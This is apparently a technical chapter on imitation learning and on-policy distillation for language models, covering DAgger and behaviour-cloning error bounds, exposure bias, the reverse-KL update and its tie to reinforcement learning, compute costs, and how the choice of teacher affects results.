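Imitation learning is the study of how to copy an expert's decisions. For language models, the expert is the teacher or the person who writes the examples, and each decision is the choice of a token. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner trained only on situations the expert reached. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε over those situations, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

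The bound follows because the learner has at most an εT chance of leaving the expert's path at some point, and once it has left, it can incur a loss of up to 1 at each remaining step. The bound holds even if recovery from a mistake is impossible, but it requires ε to be at least the true error rate on new situations the expert would reach, so a low error rate on the training examples alone is not enough.

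Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 284 mistakes for an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. For the same values the bound gives 1,000, which would mean a mistake at every step, so the bound is informative only when ε is well below 1/T.

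Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the expert also labels situations that the learner reaches:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches. The expert may make some of the decisions in early rounds.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these situations.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain the learner on everything, and return to step 2.
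5. After the last round, keep the learner that performs best on validation data.

If a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most ε in the situations the learner itself reaches, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. As before, each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues prove this by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u multiplied by the chance of a disagreement at that step.

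If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to εT. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT². The two bounds also measure ε on different prefixes, one on the expert's and the other on the learner's own. A learner may have an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's prefixes and a much higher one on its own, so we can't tell how much a particular model would gain just by replacing T² with T in the formula.

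DAgger is guaranteed to find such a learner only under further assumptions. The expert must be available to label any situation, and the share of decisions it makes must shrink quickly over the rounds. The training loss must be bounded and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the simplest version of the theorem assumes unlimited samples in each round. The ε in the result is the loss of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so it is small only if some available policy can copy the expert in those situations. Even when ε is small, the bound includes an added constant.

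Any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy can replace the retraining step. But neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem gives a reason to train on student-written text but does not guarantee that this will work. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) applied DAgger to text generators, and Thinking Machines cites DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation.

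### When expert text is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that training on an expert's demonstrations can avoid the quadratic cost. Behaviour cloning is the name for this kind of training in imitation learning, and with the log loss it is the same as SFT. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward that the learner loses relative to the expert satisfies:

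$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is expected total reward, R is the largest total reward an answer can receive, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length T does not appear. If a checker marks the whole answer right or wrong, R is 1 however long the answer is, so longer answers need no more demonstrations. If every token can receive a reward of up to 1, R equals T, and the loss grows linearly with length.

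The result depends on these conditions:

- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is called realizability.
- The expert is deterministic, so it always makes the same decision in the same situation.
- Total reward lies between 0 and R.
- The complexity of the set of policies, log |Π|, does not grow with T. Using the same weights at every step, as a transformer does, makes this plausible but does not ensure it.
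- The learner minimises the log loss on independent demonstrations.

The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together under these conditions. At an error rate of 0.001 per token, about 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one error if the errors are independent. If the errors are concentrated, one answer in 1,000 could be wrong throughout and the others perfect. Concentrated errors can keep the per-token rate high even after training on many demonstrations, because all the tokens in one answer may be wrong together. The older analysis then multiplied that rate by T, as if the errors were spread across many answers.

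The log loss avoids this by summing over tokens to give the log-probability of a whole answer. When the expert is deterministic, minimising this loss limits the share of answers in which the learner disagrees with the expert on at least one token. That share is the same whether the expert or the learner writes the answer, because both write the same text until they first disagree. The learner therefore seldom reaches prefixes that the examples do not cover.

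When the teacher samples its tokens and so is not deterministic, Foster and colleagues find that the loss generally shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. The loss is still independent of length if total reward is fixed. If every token can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² when a single decision can greatly change the expected total. Foster and colleagues also prove that for some sets of policies, querying the teacher during training does not improve on these rates.

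Realizability is the condition most likely to fail in language-model distillation. A small student may be unable to copy a large teacher, however many examples it sees. If even the best available policy has a fixed error rate on the expert's prefixes, a factor of T can return. Foster and colleagues recover a bound without this factor by requiring the student to assign probabilities to whole answers that are close to the expert's. But small gaps at every token add up, so this requirement is harder to meet for longer answers.

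Learning from the expert's corrections can help even in a short task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first decision is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner using only demonstrations has to copy the first decision, and needs more demonstrations as that decision becomes more complex. A learner using DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes.

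The experiments by Foster and colleagues match the theory best where realizability is easy to ensure. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where learner and expert had the same architecture, increasing the length from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the loss. The loss did grow with length in their one language task, in which small transformers had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length.

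### What happens after a model's mistake

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that exposure bias causes errors to accumulate and lowers the quality of generated text. Perplexity, a common measure based on the SFT loss, does not reveal this because researchers calculate it on prefixes from reference text. *DistillLens* (2026) uses an alternative measure proposed by Arora and colleagues, which adds up the forward KL from teacher to student over student-written prefixes and compares the total with what it would be without exposure bias. For example, if the student's divergence would be 0.10 nats per token without exposure bias and is 0.13 on its own prefixes, the excess is 30%.

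Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption that a model's error rate stays constant. Under that assumption, a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself would have an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To separate new mistakes from old ones, they checked whether each addition was correct given the model's previous total. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the runs went on.

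They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was correct, so a long history alone was no longer much of a problem, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. They also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the history helped ordinary models too, which fits the second explanation. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not fully solve the problem.

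The experiment shows that errors in the context can cause further errors, but it does not compare training methods, so it cannot show how much SFT contributes. The task is also artificial. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled this effect, but warned that such judgements are subjective.

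Agents also recover from some mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on BFCL-v3 and 96% on τ²-bench, two tests of tool use over several turns, and that its unaided recovery was limited. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 72% of their errors in successful runs and 38% in unsuccessful ones. An uncorrected error can itself cause a run to fail, so this difference does not measure how much recovery helps. But these agents recovered from some errors even in unsuccessful runs, which puts them between the extremes of the toy example.

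### Faster learning from teacher text, but a lower ceiling

Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, compared text written by the teacher with text written by the student. The teacher was the student's starting model, prompted with the question and its correct answer. The student received only the question and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of the response by minimising forward KL.

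On questions about a cyclone that happened after the model's training data ended, off-policy training needed about a fifth as many training tokens as on-policy training to reach 78% accuracy, but on-policy training eventually reached a higher accuracy. These results came from single runs with 100 test questions, though averages over three runs showed the same pattern on this task and on chemistry questions. On questions about a fictional company's internal memo, off-policy training finished close to the best method.

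Repeated training on the same answers may have contributed to the lower ceiling, along with the source of the text. The off-policy runs reused one set of teacher answers, in some cases more than 70 times, while the on-policy runs produced new text throughout. Other tasks may also not show the same gap, since the source of the text made little difference to average accuracy in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments.

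Talaei and colleagues also measured the loss at each token position before training. On student-written text about the cyclone, the loss fell from about 1.5–2.0 nats per token near the beginning to about 0.5 by position 75. It stayed higher on teacher-written text. In longer chemistry answers written by the student, the loss beyond position 512 was about one-seventeenth of its value at positions 5 to 8.

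The loss can fall without the student becoming more accurate, because it measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. A teacher continuing the student's text may predict the same next token as the student even when the answer has already gone wrong. In one example, the student began a generic description of a company's marketing team, while the teacher would have named the team's leadership. After the student's first few generic words, the information in the teacher's prompt made little difference to what should come next. Student-written text therefore covers the right prefixes, but the student may learn little from many of them.

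The proposed solution, speculative self-distillation, mixes student and teacher tokens within each answer. The student generates each token unless its probabilities differ from the teacher's by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher generates it. The training loss applies to every token. The method becomes off-policy at a very low threshold and on-policy at a very high one. In runs on the company memo, the teacher generated up to 43% of the tokens early in training but 1% to 5% by the end.

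Compared with on-policy training, the mixed method used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens across the three tasks, with average accuracy between 1.35 points lower and 0.15 points higher. On chemistry, it matched the best on-policy accuracy in about 130 minutes instead of 414, although it used a second processor for the teacher. A separate run with Qwen2.5-7B measured how much general ability the model lost while learning chemistry:

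| Training text | Chemistry accuracy | Change in average score on six general tests | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written, SFT | 65.0% | −6.6 points | 1.82 million |
| Teacher-written, forward KL | 65.3% | −6.7 points | 1.82 million |
| Student-written | 71.0% | −4.5 points | 2.84 million |
| Mixed | 73.5% | −1.4 points | 2.20 million |

The mixed method used a lower learning rate in this experiment, which could explain part of its smaller loss of general ability. Talaei and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the same questions on which they reported accuracy. This probably inflates the mixed method's accuracy most, because it had more settings to tune.

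On-policy training also takes longer per token. In the chemistry experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B, it took about 42 minutes per million tokens, mostly to generate text, while SFT on stored answers took about 9. Comparing token counts alone therefore understates how much time off-policy training saves, provided its lower final accuracy is acceptable.

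## On-policy distillation step by step

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher scores every token to provide the training signal. The basic algorithm takes only a few lines of code. One teacher can sharply raise a student's accuracy in a few hundred training steps, while another teacher with higher test scores may not improve the same student.

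### The training loop

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of prompts
    the student writes an answer to each prompt
    for each token y_t, with prefix c_t:
        s_t = log S(y_t | c_t)    # recorded while the student writes
        q_t = log T(y_t | c_t)    # one teacher pass over the whole answer
        a_t = q_t - s_t           # held constant in the next line
    loss = - average of a_t * log S(y_t | c_t)
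    change the student's weights to reduce the loss
```

S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token. The teacher only scores text that the student has already written, so it can process all of it in a single pass, whereas writing an answer takes one pass per token. The log-ratio a_t is positive when the teacher gives the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and negative when the teacher's probability is lower.

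The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with a_t in place of the advantage. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a_t is specific to each token. Thinking Machines notes that if a reinforcement learning program already has a KL penalty, switching to on-policy distillation can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher. Training can also use unfinished answers, because no score depends on how the answer ends.

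The program has to hold a_t constant when it computes the gradient. As Helwig explains in *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a guide to the method in the training library verl, the teacher's log-probability does not depend on the student's weights, so a program that differentiates the log-ratio directly drops the teacher's term. The student would then receive the same update from any teacher.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the log-ratios are:

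| Token | Teacher | Student | Coefficient a | Student's probability × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.336 | +0.168 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.693 | +0.069 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.386 | −0.555 |
| Average under the student | | | | −0.317 |

The average coefficient is −0.317, the negative of the reverse KL, so training that raises the average lowers the reverse KL. B has a larger coefficient than A even though the teacher gives A a higher probability, because the coefficient measures how far the student's probability for a token falls below the teacher's. When the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, every coefficient is zero.

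### Why a penalty does not name a replacement

Suppose the student draws C and receives the coefficient −1.386. The update changes the logit of each token v in proportion to:

$$a_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - S(v)\big)$$

For the token the student drew, the bracket is one minus the student's probability for that token, and for any other token it is the negative of the student's probability for that token. C's logit therefore falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives those tokens. The teacher influences this step only through the single number a_t, as Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*.

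| Token | Logit change when the student draws C | Average change over the student's draws (reverse KL) | Change under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.693 | +0.327 | +0.200 |
| B | +0.139 | +0.101 | +0.100 |
| C | −0.832 | −0.428 | −0.300 |

Swapping the teacher's probabilities for A and B, so that B became more likely than A, would not change the column for drawing C. A would still gain five times as much as B, although the teacher would now give A less probability than the student does. The average over all draws would correct this, lowering A slightly and raising B. But the student rarely reaches the same long prefix twice, so the correction has to come from draws at similar prefixes.

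The problem is worse for tokens that the student rarely writes. If the student gave B a probability of 0.001 and A 0.599, B would come up once in a thousand draws. Even reverse KL computed exactly over the whole vocabulary would raise B's logit by only 0.006, because it weights each change by the student's probability. Forward KL would raise it by 0.199.

An assistant that almost never admits ignorance is in this position. The teacher can penalise the opening of a confident guess, but the probability taken from it will mostly go to other confident openings. As with reinforcement learning, it would help to start with SFT on a few written examples of admitting ignorance.

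Some variants supply the replacement directly. Song and Zheng describe AOPD, which shows the student the teacher's most probable tokens whenever the coefficient is zero or negative. Zhang proposes moving probability from the penalised token towards alternatives that already have high probability under both models, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Two papers from 2023

After the 2020 work that applied DAgger to text generators, two 2023 papers turned distillation on student-written text into the methods developers now use for large language models.

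*MiniLLM* (2023) minimises the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's probabilities for whole answers. It argues that this mode-seeking objective suits small students, because a small student trained with forward KL writes text to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Reverse KL is an average over answers sampled from the student, so *MiniLLM* estimates the gradient with reinforcement learning methods.

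Agarwal and colleagues called their method generalised knowledge distillation, or GKD. It treats the student's text as fixed, compares the two models' probabilities at every prefix, and computes the gradient directly through the student's probabilities, without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the student was FLAN-T5 Large, which solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, and the teacher was a copy fine-tuned on GSM8K, which solved 20.5%. Students that learned from this teacher scored higher than it did, and the best of them trained only on their own text.

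The loop above uses the reinforcement learning update from *MiniLLM*, but gives each token credit only for the disagreement at its own position. On average, this produces the same update as GKD when GKD uses reverse KL and trains only on student-written text.

### How much of the teacher's distribution to use

Comparing only the sampled token requires the least data from the teacher, which returns one number per position. Comparing the full vocabulary gives an exact divergence at each prefix, but requires 1.5 billion probabilities for an answer of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. Top-K distillation falls between the two, comparing only the K most probable tokens.

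Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared these options with one student and one teacher on mathematics. Using only the sampled token gave about the same accuracy as using the student's top 4, 16 or 64 tokens, and only top-1 was clearly worse. The sampled token varies from draw to draw, so over time it covers everything the student is likely to write, whereas top-1 always scores the student's most probable token, and a small change in the student can change which token that is. Top-4 was less stable than top-16 late in training, so a larger K may be safer even if it does not raise the final score.

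Top-K also requires choosing between the student's top tokens and the teacher's. In the three-token example, the student's top two are A and C, which leaves out B, the token whose probability is most too low in the student. The teacher's top two are A and B. Forward KL on these still lowers C's probability, because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so any combined gain for A and B comes from C. According to Helwig, the programs that serve the teacher can usually return its top tokens but not its probabilities for an arbitrary list of tokens. verl therefore offers forward KL on the teacher's top tokens but not reverse KL on the student's.

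This restriction fits the case for forward KL, which can raise the probability of tokens that the student rarely writes and gave steadier results across learning rates in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. Reverse KL needs only the sampled token, and *MiniLLM* also argues for it when the student is small.

Developers who keep the sampled token can reduce the noise in the update by subtracting a baseline, as in reinforcement learning. Song and Zheng's vOPD method subtracts the average coefficient at each prefix, which leaves the expected update unchanged. In the example this average is −0.317, so the three coefficients become +0.653, +1.010 and −1.069. Other methods compute the contribution of the most probable tokens exactly and add a sampled correction for the rest, which on average recovers the full-vocabulary update.

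### Credit for later disagreement

An early token can lead the student to prefixes where it disagrees with the teacher, even if the teacher had no objection to the token itself. The loop above ignores this. *MiniLLM* accounts for it by adding up all the log-ratios from the current position to the end of an answer of N tokens:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} \log \frac{T(y_k \mid c_k)}{S(y_k \mid c_k)}$$

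If the log-ratios of four successive tokens are −0.1, −0.2, −1.5 and −0.2, their returns are −2.0, −1.9, −1.7 and −0.2. The returns of the first two tokens now include the third token's −1.5, whether or not they caused that disagreement. Over many samples, the parts of the return that a token did not influence cancel out, but in any one sample they add noise.

According to Zhang, the return gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for whole answers. The current log-ratio does so only for the current prefix and leaves out a token's effect on everything after it, but it is much less noisy. Under one analysis that Zhang cites, doubling the length of an answer can multiply the variance by up to 4 with the current log-ratio and by up to 16 with the return.

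In practice, most developers credit only the current token. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and saw no improvement. Song and Zheng report on γOPD, which multiplies each later log-ratio by a further factor of γ. With γ at 1, which is the full return, the gradients became very large and the student's choices quickly lost their variety, while an intermediate value worked better. *MiniLLM* needed several additions to keep training stable, including some text sampled partly from the teacher and a correction for length. Without these two, the student could reduce the reverse KL by writing short, repetitive or meaningless answers.

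In a worked example from Thinking Machines, the current log-ratio assigned credit sensibly. A small model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The much larger teacher most heavily penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. The credit was well placed because the teacher penalised the student's error where it began, which a teacher is not guaranteed to do. Song and Zheng cite a constructed case in which an early decision causes all the later disagreement but receives no credit for it.

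### The same objective as reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation with reverse KL is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, derive this in a few lines. Let S(y|x) and T(y|x) now stand for the probabilities of whole answers. Minimising the reverse KL means maximising:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\big[\log T(y \mid x) - \log S(y \mid x)\big]$$

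Add and subtract the log-probability of the answer under any reference model:

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{S(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The last term is the KL divergence from the student to the reference model. The expression is therefore the reinforcement learning objective from earlier, with β equal to 1 and the reward:

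$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The earlier formula for the best policy confirms the result. With this reward and β set to 1, the reference model cancels out, so the best policy is the teacher whichever reference model is used.

This reward splits into one term per token, so it is dense, and it needs no trained reward model. It measures how much more probable an answer is under the teacher than under the reference model, which may not match the answer's quality. Thinking Machines calls the signal "unhackable" in the limited sense that a low reverse KL always means text that is probable under the teacher. If the teacher is confidently wrong, the student earns reward for making the same mistake. The equivalence applies to whole answers, so it holds exactly for the *MiniLLM* return but only approximately when each token gets credit for its own position alone.

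Once the objective has this form, a developer can change the weight of the reward. Yang and colleagues multiply it by a factor λ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation. The ideal student then gives each answer a probability proportional to:

$$T(y \mid x)\left(\frac{T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda - 1}$$

A λ below 1 mixes the teacher with the reference model, while a λ above 1 moves the target past the teacher, further from the reference. In the three-token example, with the untrained student as the reference, λ = 0.5 raises the target for C from 0.10 to 0.21, and λ = 1.25 lowers it to about 0.07.

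Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B. They made one teacher for mathematics and one for programming by training copies of the student with GRPO, then distilled each teacher back into the original model.

| | Mathematics (four tests) | Programming (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student after distillation, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
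| Student after distillation, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

With ordinary distillation the student matched the teacher, and with the stronger reward it slightly outperformed the teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so the whole gain can't be explained by the teacher being undertrained. But the gain is small, and Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 using the same tests. At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell, which they attribute to the student over-optimising tokens with extreme log-ratios.

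When the teacher was a much larger model that averaged 59.7% in mathematics, the same student reached 35.1% with SFT on the teacher's answers, 42.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3% with λ = 1.25, all well below the teacher's score. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) builds on the same link with reinforcement learning to reuse answers from earlier versions of the student, so training would need less new text.

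### What it costs

The best-known cost comparison comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers, and continued its training in two ways:

| | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
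| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on all six tests and used a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the share of AIME'24 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so that difference is one problem.

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the result with public models. Its researchers started with Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned by SFT on 400,000 prompts to score 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four answers each. The researchers estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT instead would take 9 times as much computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

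Both ratios depend on the earlier extrapolation to 2 million prompts and leave out the initial SFT, which on-policy distillation also needed. Counting that SFT for both methods, using the researchers' figures, reduces the advantage to between three and five times. The saving is still large, and this range more accurately describes the full path from base model to 70%.

Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher needed as much reinforcement learning as the student would have, or 17,920 GPU-hours, then training it and distilling it into one student would take 19,720 GPU-hours, more than training the student directly with reinforcement learning. With two students, distillation would take 21,520 GPU-hours in total, against 35,840 for reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore saves compute when a suitable teacher already exists or when several students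 share one. Developers who release models in many sizes are usually in this situation, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same recipe for the smaller models in a later series.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), most of the time in each training step went on generating the student's text rather than running the teacher. A step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher took 868 seconds on average. Replacing that teacher with three frozen models, including one of 8 billion parameters, increased this by only 20%, to 1,043 seconds.

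On-policy distillation can work with very few prompts. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME'24. Even when the question stays the same, each new answer contains new prefixes for the teacher to score.

### Why a stronger teacher may teach nothing

Li and colleagues trained the same small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student further trained with reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B in mathematics. The student closed more than 80% of the performance gap to JustRL-1.5B but did not measurably improve with the larger model as its teacher.

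They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. It lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to almost exactly the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student did. Distillation moves the student towards the teacher's next-token probabilities, and the two teachers apparently had similar probabilities on the student's text. A teacher's test score doesn't measure this similarity, so it is a poor guide to what the student will learn.

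From these and similar runs, Li and colleagues draw two conditions for success:

- The teacher must have learned something that the student's own training did not include. In two model families, teachers with additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than teachers that had only gone through the same training as the student.
- The two models must reason in compatible ways. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO than from the standard Qwen3-4B, although the two teachers had similar scores.

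Compatibility is measured by how many of the student's top 16 tokens are also among the teacher's top 16. In successful runs this overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. The shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of both models' probability, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16. The overlap is easy to monitor, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because in the comparison of the two Qwen teachers it eventually converged while the difference in accuracy remained.

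The failed teacher's scores did contain useful information. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect student answer, the correct answer had the higher average log-ratio 75% of the time with the failed teacher and 73% of the time with the successful one. Li and colleagues suggested that the failed teacher's corrections at different tokens pull the weights in conflicting directions and cancel out, but they did not test this.

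Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, did. They treat the logit changes that reverse KL asks for at a prefix, such as +0.327, +0.101 and −0.428 in the three-token example, as a request from the teacher. The squared length of the resulting gradient is then a product of three quantities:

$$\|u\|^2 = P \times A \times C$$

P is the average squared size of the requests. A, the accessibility, measures how strongly the student's weights respond to a request of a given size. C, the coherence, measures how well the responses from different prefixes add up, from 0 if they cancel completely to 1 if they all point the same way.

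For 7-billion-parameter students, accessibility was nearly equal with the successful and the failed teacher, but coherence was about three times as high with the successful one. This supports the idea that the failed teacher's corrections cancel out. The total gradients were still similar in size because the failed teacher's corrections were larger, so a developer who watched only gradient size would have missed the problem.

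For the smaller students, with 1.5 billion parameters, coherence differed less at the start. But by step 200, the student with the successful teacher had become about twice as responsive to that teacher's original requests, while the other student had become slightly less responsive. Cancellation is therefore only part of the explanation.

The teachers also corrected different parts of the student's output. Those trained with reinforcement learning made their largest corrections mainly at the starts of sentences and at points where the student chooses its next step, such as checking a result. The larger teachers made more of theirs in the middle of sentences, on digits and mathematical facts. A small student may learn when to check its work more easily than it acquires a larger model's knowledge, but the experiments do not test this directly.

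### When agreement improves and answers get worse

A student can also become less accurate even as it learns to match its teacher more closely. Hong and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had never learned to write long chains of reasoning. The training loss fell substantially overall, but within 100 steps the student's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, had dropped well below its starting level.

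Distillation from the teacher made the student less likely to answer too early. At a fixed set of prefixes where the student could either answer or keep reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 100, overshooting the teacher's 0.30. At step 20 this did no harm, because answering and continuing led to a correct result about equally often. By step 100, the student succeeded in only 8% of the cases where it continued, compared with 60% for the teacher from the same prefixes.

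The student had learned to keep reasoning but not to reason well, and its answers became long and incoherent. The teacher's predictions on such text grew uncertain, and from then on the loss fell mainly because the student was learning to match them. The original DeepSeek student, which could already sustain long reasoning, improved with the same teacher.

SFT on the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation largely prevented the decline. Hong and colleagues trained the Qwen student on such solutions for one to four passes. Before distillation, its accuracy on MATH was between 45.7% and 47.1% regardless of the number of passes. After 100 steps of on-policy distillation, it was 45.9% with one pass and 56.2% with four. Accuracy measured right after SFT was therefore a poor guide to how many passes to use.

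Li and colleagues found a similar benefit when they first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of its teacher's answers. The overlap was higher from the start, and the student finished with a higher score than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. The prepared student also had more training in total, which may account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues also got better results just by formatting the problems as they had appeared in the teacher's training.

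Hong and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with further SFT on the teacher's text, using the same prompts and number of updates to control for the amount of training. The students that switched to on-policy distillation solved more AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, whether they had one attempt or 32, and solved them more reliably. The result held for prepared students from the Qwen and Llama families, but each run used a single random seed and all the tasks were mathematical.

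## Where the teacher comes from

On-policy distillation can only pass on a behaviour that some model already shows, so the developer has to find or make that model first. This teacher can be a larger model, a specialist trained by reinforcement learning, an earlier checkpoint of the student, or the student itself with extra text in its prompt. Adding text to the prompt takes the fewest resources, but it works only if the model can already use that text.

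### Larger models, specialists and earlier checkpoints

A larger model is the traditional choice, but a better teacher does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, who varied the teacher but kept the student's size and number of training tokens fixed. As the teacher improved, the student at first predicted held-out text better and then worse. With more training tokens, a different teacher became the best. Busbridge and colleagues studied pre-training on ordinary text, so their formula does not apply directly to on-policy distillation, but Li and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher can fail.

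A specialist teacher is usually a copy of the student that the developer has trained further on one subject. Yang and colleagues, for example, used mathematics and programming teachers of this kind. Such a copy uses the same tokens as the student and reasons in much the same way.

An earlier checkpoint, used as the teacher, can restore abilities that later training damaged, but it can't teach the model new ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of tool use, and its average score on six general tests fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. They then used the original model as the teacher on general prompts, and the average recovered to 63.7% while accuracy on tool use stayed at 63%.

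### The same model with privileged context

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with privileged context in its prompt. The student first answers the ordinary prompt x. The program then places the same answer after a longer prompt that also contains the context c, and reads off the copy's probability for each token. The log-ratio from the basic training loop becomes:

$$a_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

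This formula uses the same weights π in both terms, although the teacher's weights may also lag behind the student's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. With this feedback in its prompt, the same model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, so it can locate the mistake without seeing a corrected solution.

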